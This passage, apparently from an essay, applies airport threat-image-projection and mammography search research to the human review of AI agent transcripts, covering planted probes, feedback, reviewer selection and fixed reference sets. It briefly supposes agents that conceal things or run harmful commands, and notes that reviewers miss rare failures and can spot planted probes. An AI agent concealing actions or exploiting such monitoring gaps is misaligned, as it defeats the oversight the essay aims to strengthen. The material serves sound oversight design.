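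Becker and colleagues suggest that a mixture of guns, knives and bombs might lead people to look for weapons in general, though nobody has shown this. The equivalent for AI would be probes in which agents conceal a wide range of things in a variety of ways. These might teach reviewers to notice concealment itself, but they would not help with an agent that does harm openly.

Reviewers could also study what ordinary work looks like. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* reports four experiments in which novices learned to recognise 14 kinds of permitted item instead of threats, and could then search simulated baggage effectively. The researchers designed this training partly for threats that are hard to predict. Similarly, a grader who knows how agents normally fix a date format might notice a step that does not belong, even without having seen that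 kind of failure before.

### Fictional threats at airports

Airports have used probes for years in a system called *threat image projection*. It adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the images of 1–4% of passengers' bags. When a screener presses the alarm button, the system immediately shows whether the threat was a added picture. If it was, the screener has to check the bag again with the picture removed.

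Evidence that this helps screeners find real threats is limited. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that had adopted the system, compared with those that had not, and screeners found the work more engaging. But those airports may also differ in other ways, and US rules keep the performance data secret.

More is known about using the system to measure performance. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many threats each screener must see for the scores to be reliable. Reliability is the share of the variation between screeners' scores that reflects real differences in skill. About 100 threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as screeners caught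 fewer than 90% of them on average. They recommend at least 0.8 if a poor score has consequences for the screener, and reaching that level took 214 threats on average.

The scores also predicted how screeners did in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. A screener whose hit rate on fictional threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they caught of the fictional ones. In earlier research at another airport, screeners thought about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic, which may make those images easier to spot.

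The system is therefore better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats they catch. At this airport it also recorded only hits and misses, so a screener could improve their score by flagging more bags. A system that shows complete stored images of bags can include harmless ones, so it can also measure false alarms.

### Known cancers or a second reader?

Many breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. Chen and Howe asked whether a clinic could use the second radiologist's time better by having each radiologist read half as many real mammograms, plus others known to show cancer.

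Researchers tested two remedies with volunteers who looked for a faint T on a noisy background. In the first, double reading, two people judged each image and a third settled disagreements. In the second, one person judged each image but also saw many extra images that all contained a T, which raised the share of images with a T from 4% to 44%. The researchers told the volunteers about the extra images, since a clinic could not deceive its radiologists. Other volunteers checked the images in which someone had reported a T.

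Inserted targets probably raised both hits and false alarms compared with double reading, and the evidence for better discrimination was weak. In a second experiment, which used fuzzy disks that looked more like tumours, hits and false alarms rose again, and discrimination was about the same under both methods. Chen and Howe decided they could not recommend a clinical trial. But each experiment had only seven pairs of initial readers and could easily have missed a modest benefit.

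Inserting targets also took more time than double reading, although both methods had the same number of images to read. In the first experiment, volunteers spent an average of 22.8 seconds before answering "absent" when targets were inserted, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading. The average time per image rose less, by roughly a fifth, because they saw fewer images without a target.

The comparison was with a second reader, so inserted cases may still help someone who works alone. A company that already has two people read each transcript has less reason to replace one of them with inserted cases, and might do better to give the two readers different tasks. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) describes research in which people missed fewer rare targets when each person looked for a different kind.

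### Rewards, feedback and motivation

Hadjipanayi and colleagues also tested rewards. In each of their experiments, 36 people looked for three targets that differed in how common they were. When the rarer targets earned more points, people missed fewer of them and found them faster than when all targets earned the same. But prevalence still influenced people more than reward did, and the points earned only entries to a £25 lottery. Earlier studies found conflicting evidence on whether rewards help. A company would also have to know which rare failures to reward, and paying only for hits would encourage reviewers to flag more innocent transcripts.

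An easier but dishonest remedy is to tell people that they are missing more targets than they really are. When Schwark, Sandry and colleagues tried this in *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* (2012), people found more targets but raised more false alarms. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) compared false feedback with more honest ways to motivate people, in experiments where 4% of the images contained a target.

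| What the researchers did | Material | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told people they missed about 40% of cancers, twice the average | Mammograms | Fell | Rose |
| Told people they missed slightly fewer cancers than average | Mammograms | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Told people that both their error rates were worse than average | Mammograms | No reliable change | Rose |
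| Had people sign a pledge to do their best | Letters | Fell | No reliable change |
| Had people sign the same pledge | Mammograms | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Had people read an appeal about saving lives | Mammograms | Fell | No reliable change |

People who were told they made too many errors of both kinds raised more false alarms but did not find more cancers. Exaggerated feedback would be a poor choice for a company anyway, because reviewers who discovered the deception could reasonably distrust all later feedback. The appeal about saving lives costs almost nothing, so it is worth trying. But each group had only 20 people, none with medical training, and professional reviewers may already know why their work matters.

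### Delays, warnings and other instructions

Forcing people to wait before they answer prevents some accidental responses in easy searches but, according to Chen and Howe, does not reduce misses in difficult ones. A short delay might therefore help a user who approves commands by reflex, but it is unlikely to help a grader who has misunderstood a transcript. Becker and colleagues cite two studies of another remedy, in which an eye tracker showed people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. People did not search more thoroughly or miss fewer rare targets.

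Warnings have not worked well either. Celani and Guevara Pinto (2024), in *Manipulating Processing Biases to Mitigate the Low Prevalence Effect*, note that explicit warnings about the effect had not eliminated it. A warning also made no significant difference to the drivers who looked for road hazards.

Telling people the true prevalence should help more, because the best threshold depends on it. But they may trust their own experience instead. In *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, Tai and colleagues (2026) studied people searching for explosive hazards in a simulated emergency and concluded that expectations learned from experience can override explicit instructions. Miss rates were low in every condition, so the persistent errors were probably false alarms. A red-teamer who moves to ordinary transcripts could know that only one in 1,000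 is bad and still flag too many.

One change of instructions greatly reduced the low-prevalence effect. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* (2022), Taylor, Hilchey and colleagues asked people to pick the object most like a target in every image, whether or not the image contained one. But this means people also pick something in every image without a target. When other researchers added a second step, asking people whether the chosen object really was a target, the effect returned. Similarly, a grader could mark the most suspicious passage in each of 1,000 transcripts, but somebody would still have to decide which passages showed misbehaviour.

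If reviewers are hard to improve, a company can select people who already search well. Peltier and Becker tested 141 students and found that accuracy at 50% prevalence predicted accuracy at 10% fairly well (correlation 0.67). Combined with measures of memory, attention and personality, it explained more than half of the differences between students. The better searchers found more targets without raising more false alarms, though they generally took longer. A short test on a set in which half the transcripts are bad might therefore help a company choose reviewers.

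### Fifty probes in a thousand transcripts

Suppose a company has 1,000 ordinary transcripts, one of which is bad. The company learns almost nothing about how well its reviewers work from whether they find that one. If it mixes in 50 transcripts known to be bad, prevalence rises from 0.1% to about 4.9% (51 of 1,050).

If reviewers catch 40 of the 50 probes, their hit rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. If the probes cover five kinds of failure with ten examples each, and reviewers catch eight of the ten for one kind, the interval for that kind runs from about 49% to 94%. These estimates apply only to failures like those in the probes, so the company has no estimate for kinds of failure that the probes don't include.

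Reviewers may also recognise some probes as planted, for example because a red-teamer's prompts don't sound like a customer's. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 probes, including ten they recognised, they have caught only 30 of the other 40, so the more relevant hit rate is 75%, not 80%.

Fifty probes are enough for a rough estimate of a team's hit rate but too few to rank its members. Buser and colleagues confirmed that a standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, describes how reliability grows with the number of fictional threats:

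new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the old test's reliability, and k is the number of probes in the new test divided by the number in the old one. If 100 probes give a reliability of 0.7, then 50 give 0.54, so nearly half of the variation between reviewers' scores would be noise. At 20 minutes per transcript, each reviewer would also need almost 17 hours to read the 50 probes, on top of 333 hours for the ordinary transcripts.

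The false alarms that probes cause can also be a far bigger burden than the time spent reading the probes. Take a reviewer with a d′ of 2, for whom a miss is as bad as 99 false alarms. With one bad transcript in 1,000, the best threshold gives a 44% chance of catching it and about 16 false alarms. If the reviewer instead uses the best threshold for a prevalence of 4.9%, the chance rises to 96%, but so does the number of false alarms, to about 424. That is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm. People usually shift their threshold less than is optimal, so the real change would probably be smaller.

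The company should therefore decide whether it wants probes to measure detection or to improve it. If probes improve detection, the rate measured with them will overstate how much reviewers catch without them. For example, reviewers who catch 80% of bad transcripts when one transcript in 20 is a probe may catch fewer once the company removes the probes.

### What to tell reviewers

Secret probes could lead reviewers to believe that agents misbehave about 50 times as often as they do. A company can avoid much of this error by telling reviewers that it adds probes and roughly how many, without identifying them in advance. Chen and Howe's volunteers knew about the inserted targets and still became more willing to report a target, so telling reviewers about probes does not necessarily remove the benefit.

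A general announcement is probably not enough, because people are poor at discounting unusual cases and slow to give up expectations learned from experience. The company could identify each probe as soon as the reviewer has given a verdict, as airports do when a screener catches a fictional threat. It could also report the two kinds of case separately each month, for example as "40 of 50 planted cases caught, one real case found in 1,000". Reviewers would then have a figure for ordinary use that does not depend on how many probes they remember.

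Telling reviewers which transcripts are probes also creates a risk. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no fictional threat. If a company makes a probe by adding a harmful command to a real transcript, the reviewer should also check the original transcript, which might contain a real failure. When a reviewer flags a transcript that is not a probe, the company should say only that the transcript was not planted, because the company does not yet know whether it contains a real failure.

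If reviewers get feedback only on bad probes, they will learn about their misses but never about their false alarms. The company can balance the feedback by adding known good transcripts that look suspicious, which would also let it measure false alarms. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 bad probes and wrongly flag 4 of 50 good ones, their d′ is about 2.2. Because the good transcripts are deliberately difficult, this figure would understate how well reviewers tell good from bad in an ordinary mix.

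### A fixed set of reference cases

A company that wants to know whether its reviewers' standards are drifting needs to show them the same cases at different times. Probes that change every month aren't enough, because a lower hit rate in June might only mean that June's probes were harder.

Suppose the reference set contains 50 clearly bad transcripts, 50 borderline ones and 50 clearly good ones. In January, reviewers flag 45 of the bad ones, 10 of the borderline ones and none of the good ones. In June, they again flag 45 bad ones and no good ones, but 20 borderline ones. They recognise clear misbehaviour as well as before, but their idea of what counts as misbehaviour has widened. If they had flagged 40 bad transcripts and 4 borderline ones, they would probably have adopted a stricter criterion for flagging. If they had missed blatant cases but flagged as many borderline ones as before,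 lapses of attention would be more likely.

Small changes will not show up in a set this size. The rise from 10 to 20 borderline flags is an increase of 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 38 if different reviewers judge the cases each time.

Reviewers may also remember the cases. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the average hit rate rose over the four years, and they could not tell how much of the rise came from greater skill and how much from familiarity with the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, but a reference set loses its purpose if the company keeps replacing it. The company could instead divide a larger set into matched parts and show each reviewer a different part each time, mixed in with current transcripts. No reviewer would see a case twice, and the company could still compare how its reviewers as a group judged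 the same case in January and June.

The company should record why each reference case counts as good, bad or borderline, and have people with different backgrounds agree on the label. If only red-teamers choose the labels, the set will preserve whatever leaning they had at the time. The company must also add new cases as agents fail in new ways, and should report results on those separately so that results on the old cases remain comparable.
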